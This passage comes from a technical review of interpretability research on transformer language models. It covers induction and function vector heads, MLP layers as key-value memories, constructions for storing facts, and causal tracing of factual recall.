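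This correlation matters for earlier ablation studies. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared this with removing random heads from the same layers. The comparison controls for some layers mattering more than others, but not for whether a high-scoring induction head also carries a function vector.

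Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without this control, replacing the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the function vector heads. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, in line with earlier work, but removing function vector heads reduced it even more.

They then repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads, they spared any that were also among the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random ones, while removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

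Most of the apparent effect of induction heads on few-shot accuracy in the larger models came from heads that scored highly on both measures. When two properties tend to occur in the same heads, removing the heads that rank highest for one also tests the other. Random heads are a poor control for this overlap because they usually have neither property.

The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. It's therefore less surprising that function vector heads matter for few-shot accuracy, although the result isn't merely circular, because the heads were tested on separate tasks. The finding that the remaining induction heads matter so little in larger models doesn't depend on this advantage.

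### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the effect of the same ablations on the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. This reverses the ranking for few-shot accuracy, and the researchers consider it the main reason their conclusions differ from those of Olsson and colleagues. (In their smallest models, neither kind of ablation changed the gap much more than removing random heads. That fits poorly with the earlier ablations of small models, which used a different procedure.)

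*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) helps explain the reversal. The study applied the same exclusion rule to an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, a model grown to its final depth and a model that runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. The study also measured how much each removal increased the loss at each position over 4,096 tokens. The increase from removing function vector heads mostly levelled off after the first few tokens. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position, and in the grown and looped models it eventually became the larger of the two.

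The difference in loss between two token positions doesn't reflect damage that is equal at both. For example, suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a gap of 0.4. If removing function vector heads adds 0.3 at both positions, the gap is still 0.4. If removing induction heads adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, the gap falls to 0.2, even though the total damage is smaller.

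Olsson and colleagues had seen a related oddity in their small attention-only models, where removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They attributed this to tokens that can be predicted either from ordinary word statistics or from repetition earlier in the text. Damaging the first route leaves more for the second to contribute, so measured in-context learning rises even though the model has got worse.

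The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore fit the loss gap in small models but not few-shot accuracy in larger ones. Both are reasonable measures and both are called "in-context learning," but ablations rank the heads in opposite orders depending on which one the researcher uses.

### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to the point where Olsson and colleagues saw their sudden change. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

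Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, but by the end of training the larger models depend mainly on function vector heads. Someone who looked only at when the improvement began would probably credit induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had warned that a model's in-context learning score can stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes.

Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function vector mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads perform induction and another function at once, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention has become more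 varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits less well, because removing function vector heads without strong induction scores still hurts the model's performance a lot. Their preferred account doesn't explain the function vector heads that had low induction scores throughout. They did not remove induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads would still form, which would be a more direct test.

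### Abstract patterns and changes of format

A model can continue an arbitrary new pattern, and neither literal copying nor a stored task such as "antonym" obviously explains how. Suppose a prompt contains "lamp river lamp" and "coin glove coin", followed by "onion brick". The answer is "onion", but no earlier example contains that word, so the model has to apply the pattern to new words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), Llama3-70B solved 95% of problems of this kind, built from random tokens, after two examples.

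To find the heads responsible, they used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. The correct next word after "Lamp river lamp, onion brick" is "onion" because the first word repeats. The correct next word after "River lamp lamp, brick onion" is also "onion", but because the second word repeats. If a state copied from the second prompt into the first represents the word "onion", the answer stays the same. If it represents "repeat the second word", the answer should change to "brick".

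The results pointed to three groups of heads. Heads in early layers mark each word's role in its example. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use the sequence of roles to predict the next role, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that fills it. Yang and colleagues report that symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had found single heads that did both literal and more abstract matching, so the two studies differ on how induction becomes abstract. Yang and colleagues' study has the advantage of interventions in a 70-billion-parameter model, but these covered only one simple kind of rule.

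Function vectors are less abstract than their name suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, including antonyms and translation, from four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

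They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The top five heads of this kind included none of the top five function vector heads in any of the four models.

One experiment with Llama 3.1 70B compared function vectors with concept vectors. The prompt mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations, then asked about "salty", which the model would normally translate. A function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French antonym prompts promoted the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points,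 respectively.

Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another and again found that the function vector heads had the largest effect on the answer. The concept heads had less effect, although they represent a relation most consistently.

### A single head against a whole MLP layer

In most of these experiments, researchers compared attention heads only with each other. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, also removed MLP layers. He zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each of eight small open models and measured how well the model could still complete a copied sequence, the task on which induction heads should matter most. The effect stood out clearly from that of 24 random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 models. Other induction heads may have made up for the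 missing one, as they did in the model studied by Singh and colleagues.

Removing the MLP layer next to the induction head did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. This doesn't show that MLP layers do the copying, because a whole MLP layer is much larger than a single head and zero ablation can cause unrelated damage. But a large drop after removing a head doesn't rule out that the MLP layers are just as necessary. Saldaña Ulloa accordingly claims only that induction heads play a causal part in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

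## What MLP layers store: triggering texts and constructed models

Elhage and colleagues analyzed the weights of models without MLP layers, although these layers hold most of a standard transformer's parameters and are an obvious place to look for stored facts. A year earlier, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a way to interpret MLP weights as a memory.

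### One neuron as a key and a value

An MLP layer has two weight matrices, K and V, each with one row per neuron. (In the notation of Meng and colleagues, K corresponds to W_fc and V to W_proj.) Leaving out biases, and writing the input x as a row of numbers, the layer computes:

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

With k_i and v_i for the i-th rows of the two matrices, this is a sum over neurons:

FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

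The dot product x · k_i measures how well the input matches the row k_i. The function f, here a ReLU, turns negative matches into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer then multiplies v_i by the result and adds it to the output. Geva and colleagues call k_i a key, v_i a value, the number that multiplies v_i a coefficient, and each pair of rows a memory. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values anew for every prompt.

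Here is a layer with two neurons and vectors of length two:

| | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) |

For x = (2, 1), the matches are 3 and −1, the coefficients are 3 and 0, and the layer adds 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3). For x = (1, 2), the coefficients are 3 and 1, and the layer adds (2, 3). Suppose the unembedding maps the first number to the logit of "month" and the second to the logit of "while". Then both inputs raise the logit of "while" by 3, and the second input also raises the logit of "month" by 2.

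The name "key-value memory" comes from an earlier kind of network that applies a softmax to the match scores, so the weights on its memories sum to one. The weights in an MLP layer have no fixed total, and hundreds of its memories can be active at once.

This algebra holds for any MLP of this shape, even one with random weights, so experiments are needed to show whether a trained model's keys detect anything recognisable.

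### The texts that activate a key

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, which gives 65,536 keys. They sampled 10 keys per layer, 160 in all, and took three steps for each:

1. Run the model on every beginning of every sentence in the training text ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and record the key's coefficient.
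2. Keep the 25 beginnings with the highest coefficients.
3. Have an expert, a graduate student in language processing, describe any pattern that at least three of the 25 share, and label it "shallow" (such as a repeated word) or "semantic" (such as a common topic).

The experts found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fit at least one pattern. A key in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", whether the word meant footballers or replacement goods. A key in layer 13 responded to texts that break off partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16.

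In a second test, which did not depend on human labels, the researchers deleted one word from each of the top 50 texts for 1,600 keys and measured how much the coefficient changed. It changed more when they deleted the last word than when they deleted the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if the keys there respond to broader content.

However, the experts did not label random texts or the top texts of an untrained model as a control, so the study gives no estimate of how many patterns people would find by chance.

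### The words a value promotes

A researcher can also apply the logit lens to a single value to see which words it promotes. If a neuron stores which word follows a pattern, its value should promote the words that follow the texts its key detects.

Geva and colleagues compared each value's top word with the word that came next in the text that activated the corresponding key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000. Random drawing is a weak baseline because some words are far more common than others, so a value that always promoted "the" would easily beat it.

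The researchers also took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single word. For 46 of them, at least one of the key's top 50 texts continued with that word. One value in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of its key's top texts continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Values in the lower layers may still hold information despite their low match rate, since the logit lens can fail on early layers.

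Even in the upper layers, single memories rarely decide what the layer predicts. On 4,000 beginnings of sentences from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of the memories in each layer were active. In at least about 68% of these examples, whichever layer the researchers examined, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every single memory in it. A sum can easily do this, as in this example with two active memories:

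| | Paris | Seattle | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The layer ranks "Seattle" first, although neither memory does. In 60% of the examples where a memory's top word matched its layer's, that word was a common one such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold only very common patterns, with the rest spread over many neurons.

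The MLP layer's output blended with the residual stream in the same way. The stream's top word usually stayed the same after the layer added its output. When it changed, the new top word was rarely the layer's own top word and more often one that neither had ranked first.

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that a value predict the next word and asked whether the 30 words it promotes most have something in common. One value in the 12-layer GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". This time the experts also labelled random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. They could assign 55% of the top words of real values to a concept in the WikiText model, compared with 23% for random vectors, and 37%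 compared with 16% in GPT-2. The values carry meaning in lower layers as well as upper ones, but people find themes in the random vectors' word lists about two fifths as often as in the real ones.

The follow-up also included an intervention. Because logits add, a value changes the probability of a word w by a multiplying factor, before the softmax rescales everything:

p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m_i e_w · v_i)

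Here e_w is the unembedding vector of the word and m_i is the neuron's coefficient. If m_i e_w · v_i is 3, the factor is about 20. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues picked 10 values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to make language models produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. This is causal evidence of what a value does when someone forces its neuron on, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on that neuron for ordinary text.

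### From text patterns to facts

In these two studies, a "memory" is mainly a text pattern paired with some promoted words. A fact such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) would require a key that responds to the landmark across different wordings and a value that leads to "Seattle" when the prompt asks for the city. Neither study tested this. Comparing the promoted words with the next word in the text could miss such a neuron. The full name first appears at "Needle", where the next word is probably "is" rather than "Seattle", so a neuron that added the city there would look like a poor predictor. Later researchers extended the key-value interpretation to facts by changing neurons and weight matrices.

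A neuron's top texts show when it is active, but not whether the model uses it. Geva and colleagues did not remove any neuron to see whether an answer changed, and another neuron might cancel its contribution or supply the same one. The 25 texts are also a tiny and extreme sample. If a neuron is active on a tenth of all text, annotators have read almost none of the passages that activate it.

A comparison from October 2025 puts a number on the problem. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared MLP neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, in the hope that these will be easier to interpret than neurons. For one of the benchmark's measures, a language model summarises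 the texts that activate a feature, then uses the summary to predict which new texts will activate it. A perfect score is 1. In the middle layers of two models, the average scores were:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MLP neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MLP neurons, keeping only the 10 most active | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

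The sparse autoencoders had only a small advantage, which nearly disappeared when the researchers kept just the most active neurons. More importantly for factual recall, the neurons of an untrained network scored almost as high as those of a trained one. A language model can describe what activates an untrained network's neurons well enough to predict their activity on new text, even though that network stores no facts about the world.

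The benchmark also has a causal test, in which editing the features should change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. On a scale where 1 means every edit succeeded, both MLP neurons and autoencoder features scored about 0.01 or lower for changing the intended attribute, so a high score for description does not mean that editing the features will change the attribute.

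One of the researchers also read the top ten texts for 50 features from each source, without knowing the source of each, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 MLP neurons and 35 of the 50 autoencoder features. The experts in 2020 had found a pattern for every key, but the models and criteria were different. In 2020, a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts.

### Writing a fact into an MLP by hand

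A theorist can choose a list of facts and write down MLP weights that store them, instead of trying to work out what a trained layer stores. This proves that a network of that size can hold the facts and shows one way it can do so.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a simple construction in which every subject, relation and answer has its own unit vector, orthogonal to all the others. Under each relation, every subject has exactly one answer, and no two subjects share an answer. The layer receives the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector.

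The layer has one neuron for every possible pair of subject and answer. The neuron's key is the subject vector plus the vectors of all relations that connect that subject to that answer, and its value is the answer vector. The non-linear function squares the match between the input and the key.

Suppose the input is Space Needle + located in. The neuron for Space Needle and Seattle matches both parts, so its match is 2, which is squared to give a coefficient of 4. The neuron for Space Needle and Paris matches only the subject, and the neuron for Eiffel Tower and Paris matches only the relation. Each has a match of 1 and a coefficient of 1, so "Paris" scores 2 in total, while "Seattle" scores 4. Without the squaring, both would score 2. The non-linear function thus lets the layer respond to the combination of subject and relation, which a sum of separate responses cannot do.

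The construction includes two more sets of neurons, so that any two parts of a triple recover the third. It is wasteful, since 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require 3 million neurons even if there are few relations. Huang and colleagues chose it because it was simple enough for them to analyse how attention learns to use such a memory. They froze the MLP layer and trained the attention layer on prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model has to output the relation and then the answer. Eight training sequences were often enough. The attention layer learned to help identify which relation the examples share, while the facts stayed in the MLP layer.

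### How many facts fit

A memory can be much smaller if its facts overlap. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x, e_x the vector of the input and u_f(x) the vector of the answer, all of length one. The matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ

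Multiplying it by the vector of a particular input z gives:

W e_z = u_f(z) + Σ_{x≠z} (e_x · e_z) u_f(x)

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is interference from all the other facts. If the input vectors are at right angles, their dot products are zero and the interference disappears. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d such vectors, so the matrix can store only d facts.

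The dot product of two random vectors is typically about 1/√d in size and can be positive or negative. Most of the other facts each add the product of two such numbers, about 1/d in size, to an answer's score. Because the signs are random, the contributions from N facts add up to roughly √N/d. The correct answer scores about 1, so it should win as long as N stays well below d². For vectors the size of GPT-2 XL's, the ceiling rises from 1,600 facts toward 2.56 million, the number of entries in the matrix. Nichani and colleagues prove the precise result, that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof requires every input to have a different answer.

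For an MLP layer with m neurons, they prove that storage grows with m × d, again up to logarithmic factors. The layer's non-linear function suppresses the interference by, in effect, raising each dot product to a power. For example, cubing shrinks an overlap of 0.1 between two inputs to 0.001 but leaves a perfect match at 1.

They then consider a full one-layer transformer and a synthetic task in which one subject token and one relation token appear at random positions among noise tokens. The transformer can answer every question correctly if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow in proportion to the number of facts. With enough attention parameters, the value matrices of the heads can store all the facts, so the model does not need an MLP layer. The heads that Elhelo and Geva found to associate countries with capitals are an example of this storage in trained models,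 although those models also have MLP layers.

Information theory sets a minimum number of parameters for storing facts. Picking one answer out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a list of facts requires parameters in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate that the number of parameters required by the guarantee of Nichani and colleagues exceeds this minimum by a factor of the eleventh power of that logarithm. They propose a construction whose parameter count grows at the same rate as the minimum when the answer vectors are well separated. Its first part maps each input to a short code for the answer, and its second part, a single matrix, expands the code to full length. The code can be short because a random projection to a few dimensions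 roughly preserves the differences between vectors.

In experiments, the new construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the older one. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the new construction, but using gradient descent to find the construction's two parts reduced that gap to about 4 times. As the number of facts increased, the hand-built and trained networks grew at the same rate. This doesn't show that they work the same way, and the remaining gap suggests that the trained networks have something the construction lacks.

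An MLP that stores facts must also work inside a transformer. Dugan and colleagues froze a fact-storing MLP, placed it in a one-layer transformer and trained the rest. When they replaced it with an MLP that stored different facts, the model gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, so the answers must have come from the MLP and not the attention weights. But for this to work, they had to remove the residual connections and fix the matrices through which attention writes its output. Both changes make the model less like a normal transformer, whose residual stream is central to most methods in this field.

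They also found that MLPs holding more facts were harder for the rest of the model to use. The MLPs that were harder to use tended to have outputs that changed sharply when the input changed slightly. A capacity limit for an isolated MLP layer may therefore overstate how many facts a model can recall through it.

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies that question for one-layer transformers with attention and an MLP layer. In some of its settings, the number of facts stored by models trained with gradient descent grew in proportion to m × d, the best possible rate. Nichani and colleagues also analysed the training of a simplified model with a single attention head. For a period early in training, its answers depend only on the relation, so it gives a plausible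 city, for example, regardless of the landmark.

### Facts in the embeddings, selection by attention

In their proofs, Nichani and colleagues assign each subject a fixed random vector. In a real model, training also adjusts the embeddings, so they can store facts themselves. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows what this makes possible.

In their construction, a subject's embedding has one block of numbers per relation, and each block encodes the answer for that relation. The embedding of a landmark would have one block for its city, one for its architect and one for its year of completion. The rest of the model only has to pick the right block, which a small MLP can do with ReLUs. Suppose all entries lie between 0 and 1. If the MLP subtracts 10 from every entry outside the block for the given relation, the ReLU sets those entries to zero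 and leaves the block unchanged.

For N subjects and R relations, an embedding of length 6R log(N) + 1 is enough. The MLP layer can be removed if the embedding is slightly longer and attention does the selecting, with one head per relation, each wide enough to carry one block. The attention and MLP weights don't store any particular fact in either version, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. But each subject still needs its own row in the embedding table, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of other constructions.

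The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether gradient descent finds this solution. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings learned every fact using vectors of length 128, while models with frozen random embeddings needed a length of 512. When the embeddings were trainable, a linear map could read each answer from the subject's embedding, as the construction predicts.

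In the most direct test, the researchers froze the trained MLP layer, invented new random facts and set the subject embeddings to encode them in the format the model had learned. The frozen layer answered with substantial accuracy without further training, so it had learned to select an answer by relation, whatever the facts were. Dugan and colleagues got the opposite result when they changed a model's facts by replacing only its MLP. Both kinds of model need an MLP layer to recall facts, but they store the facts in different weights.

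The two mechanisms also fail differently. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models too small to store all the facts and classified their errors. With learned embeddings, 78–84% of errors gave a fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as naming the architect instead of the city. By chance, the rate would be 0.37%. At equal accuracy, these mix-ups made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones.

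To directly answer a question that combines facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", a model can use a wide MLP layer as a lookup table at each step, or store every possible chain of relations in the subject's embedding. With 16 relations, the second method requires 256 blocks even for chains of two. A model that writes out the intermediate answer avoids this, because it can then look up that person's embedding in the ordinary way.

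Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for pretrained models is only correlational. They trained linear probes on five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, to predict the answer's output vector from the state at the subject's last token. On Wikipedia facts that three of the models recalled correctly, the probes ranked the correct word first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked to some extent on the input embeddings, but much better on states 50–80% of the way through the network. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure builds up over the layers, especially for names that span several tokens. But MLP layers that look up facts and write them into the residual stream would produce the same improvement, so the probe results don't establish whether the facts come from the embeddings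 or from the weights in between.

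## Causal tracing: restoring activations in a corrupted run

Meng and colleagues tried to find which internal states GPT-2 XL uses when it recalls where the Space Needle is. Probes can show that a vector contains "Seattle", and hand-built networks can show that an MLP layer could store it, but neither shows which states the model uses. Meng and colleagues therefore corrupted a run until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one state at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how a cause produces its effect.

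### Mediation analysis in language models

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this reasoning to GPT-2 models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They treated an edit to the text as the drug, a neuron or attention head as the aspirin, and the model's prediction as the recovery.

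One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The researchers measure the indirect effect through one neuron by keeping "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man". They measure the direct effect by changing the word to "man" but holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

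A longer version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), points out that researchers can run the same sentence through a language model under any condition they like, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

In GPT-2 Small, changing the attention patterns of ten heads affected gendered predictions as much as changing those of all 144. In a separate test, changing about 4% of the neurons had the same effect as changing all of them. Vig and colleagues concluded that a small part of the network carries most of the bias. But the remaining heads may still matter, since some could push the prediction in opposite directions and their effects could cancel out.

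### Three runs

Meng and colleagues adapted this to facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
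3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the state with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

Let P be the probability of the correct answer o in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(restore h) its probability when the researchers restore the state h. Then:

total effect = P[o] − P\*[o]

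indirect effect of h = P\*(restore h)[o] − P\*[o]

In a hypothetical example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 after restoring the state at "Needle" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Restoring this one state recovers about 53% of the lost probability.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a grid of indirect effects, usually drawn as a heat map. These effects don't add up to the total effect. For example, the clean state at layer 15 affects the state at layer 16, so restoring either one largely brings back the same information, and that information is counted in both effects.

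### The heat map for GPT-2 XL

The researchers used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and added noise to each one ten times. The model's average probability for the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two places on the map had large indirect effects. One was at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. This was unsurprising, because restoring the very last state restores the prediction completely. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues present this early site as their main discovery. Its average effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix gives the restored probability there as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points, or just over a third of the total.)

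The state that worked best varied from fact to fact. When the researchers picked the best layer at the last subject token for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%. Choosing the highest value each time inflates this average somewhat, but layer 15 is clearly an average and not the layer where every fact becomes available.

A residual stream state contains everything that earlier layers have added, so the researchers also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at once, from four below a chosen layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Because the 6.6-point effect came from restoring MLP outputs across about a fifth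 of the network, it doesn't show that any one MLP layer recalls the fact.

### Freezing the MLP layers

Another experiment tested whether the effect of restoring the clean state at the last subject token depends on the MLP layers above it. Normally, restoring a state at layer 5 lets every later MLP layer at that position respond to the clean information. In the modified run, the researchers froze the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run, so the restored state could not change them.

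With the MLP layers frozen, restoring states in the lowest layers had little effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that the middle MLP layers add something that the low-layer states lack and the higher-layer states already contain. The experiment is stronger evidence for the MLP layers' role than the heat map alone, because it removes their contribution instead of only restoring it. It also resembles path patching, which later researchers used to isolate individual connections.

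However, the experiment doesn't show what the MLP layers add. They might supply "Seattle" from their weights, or they might do an earlier step, such as combining "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of a single landmark, that later components need to find the city. Either way, freezing the layers would make the low-layer states useless.

### The localised-recall hypothesis

Meng and colleagues proposed that, as the model processes the last token of a subject, each MLP layer in the middle of the network receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs remembered properties of that subject. These outputs would add up in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers would copy the result to the last token of the prompt. The hypothesis therefore places recall in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

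The traces provide direct evidence about these three locations, but much of the explanation comes from earlier work. Geva and colleagues had proposed that MLP layers hold memories, though not specifically of facts, and Elhage and colleagues had described attention as copying information. The traces fit both ideas, since MLP outputs matter most at the early site and attention outputs at the late one. But a trace measures only how much a component's output helps to recover an answer, so it doesn't show that the component looks up or copies anything.

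The researchers also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, citing earlier evidence that transformers tolerate changes in the order of their layers. They couldn't test a claim about weights with heat maps, so they next edited the weights of a single MLP layer.

They found similar maps in four other GPT-style models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers mattered more in the two largest. Later work, including *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), examines whether other model families show the same pattern.

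### Restoring and corrupting test different things

Vig and colleagues inserted altered states into a normal run. Meng and colleagues did the reverse, inserting normal states into a corrupted run. Restoring a state, often called denoising, tests whether that state is sufficient, but only given the rest of the corrupted run. Corrupting a state, or noising, tests whether it is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C. In the first case C needs both, and in the second, as with two heads that can each supply "Seattle", it needs only one:

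| | C needs A and B | C needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore only A in the corrupted run | Answer stays wrong | Answer recovers |
| Corrupt only A in the clean run | Answer becomes wrong | Answer stays right |

Restoring one component at a time misses a pair of components when the model needs both to produce the answer, and corrupting one at a time misses them when either is enough. A component that shows little effect on a causal tracing map may therefore be one that the model needs but that can't recover the answer alone.

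Their example of the first case is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Corrupting each part of the circuit in turn shows that the prediction depends on the head, the neuron and both words. When the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, restoring the neuron's output recovers "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron still receives the wrong second word. The restoring test therefore finds only the last step, and something similar could happen with a landmark whose name spans several tokens.

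Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, in which A and B each contribute part of the effect and C adds them up. They can sort the connections in a circuit by running both the corrupting and the restoring test. Connections that only the corrupting test detects belong to "and" combinations, those that only the restoring test detects belong to "or" combinations, and those that both tests detect are additive. They report that "or" combinations typically link backup routes for the same function, while "and" combinations link routes with different functions that the model needs together. Real components produce graded outputs, so these logical cases are a simplification.

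The corrupted run in causal tracing still contains a lot of intact information, because the noise affects only the subject and leaves the words "is in downtown" unchanged. Components that use these words to infer that the answer should be a city work in all three runs, so restoring them changes little. The map therefore shows where the model handles the subject but reveals much less about where it handles the relation. *PRISM Edit* (2026) addresses a related gap for facts that change over time, where the answer depends on a date as well as a subject. It traces the contributions of the two separately.

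### Noise or another landmark

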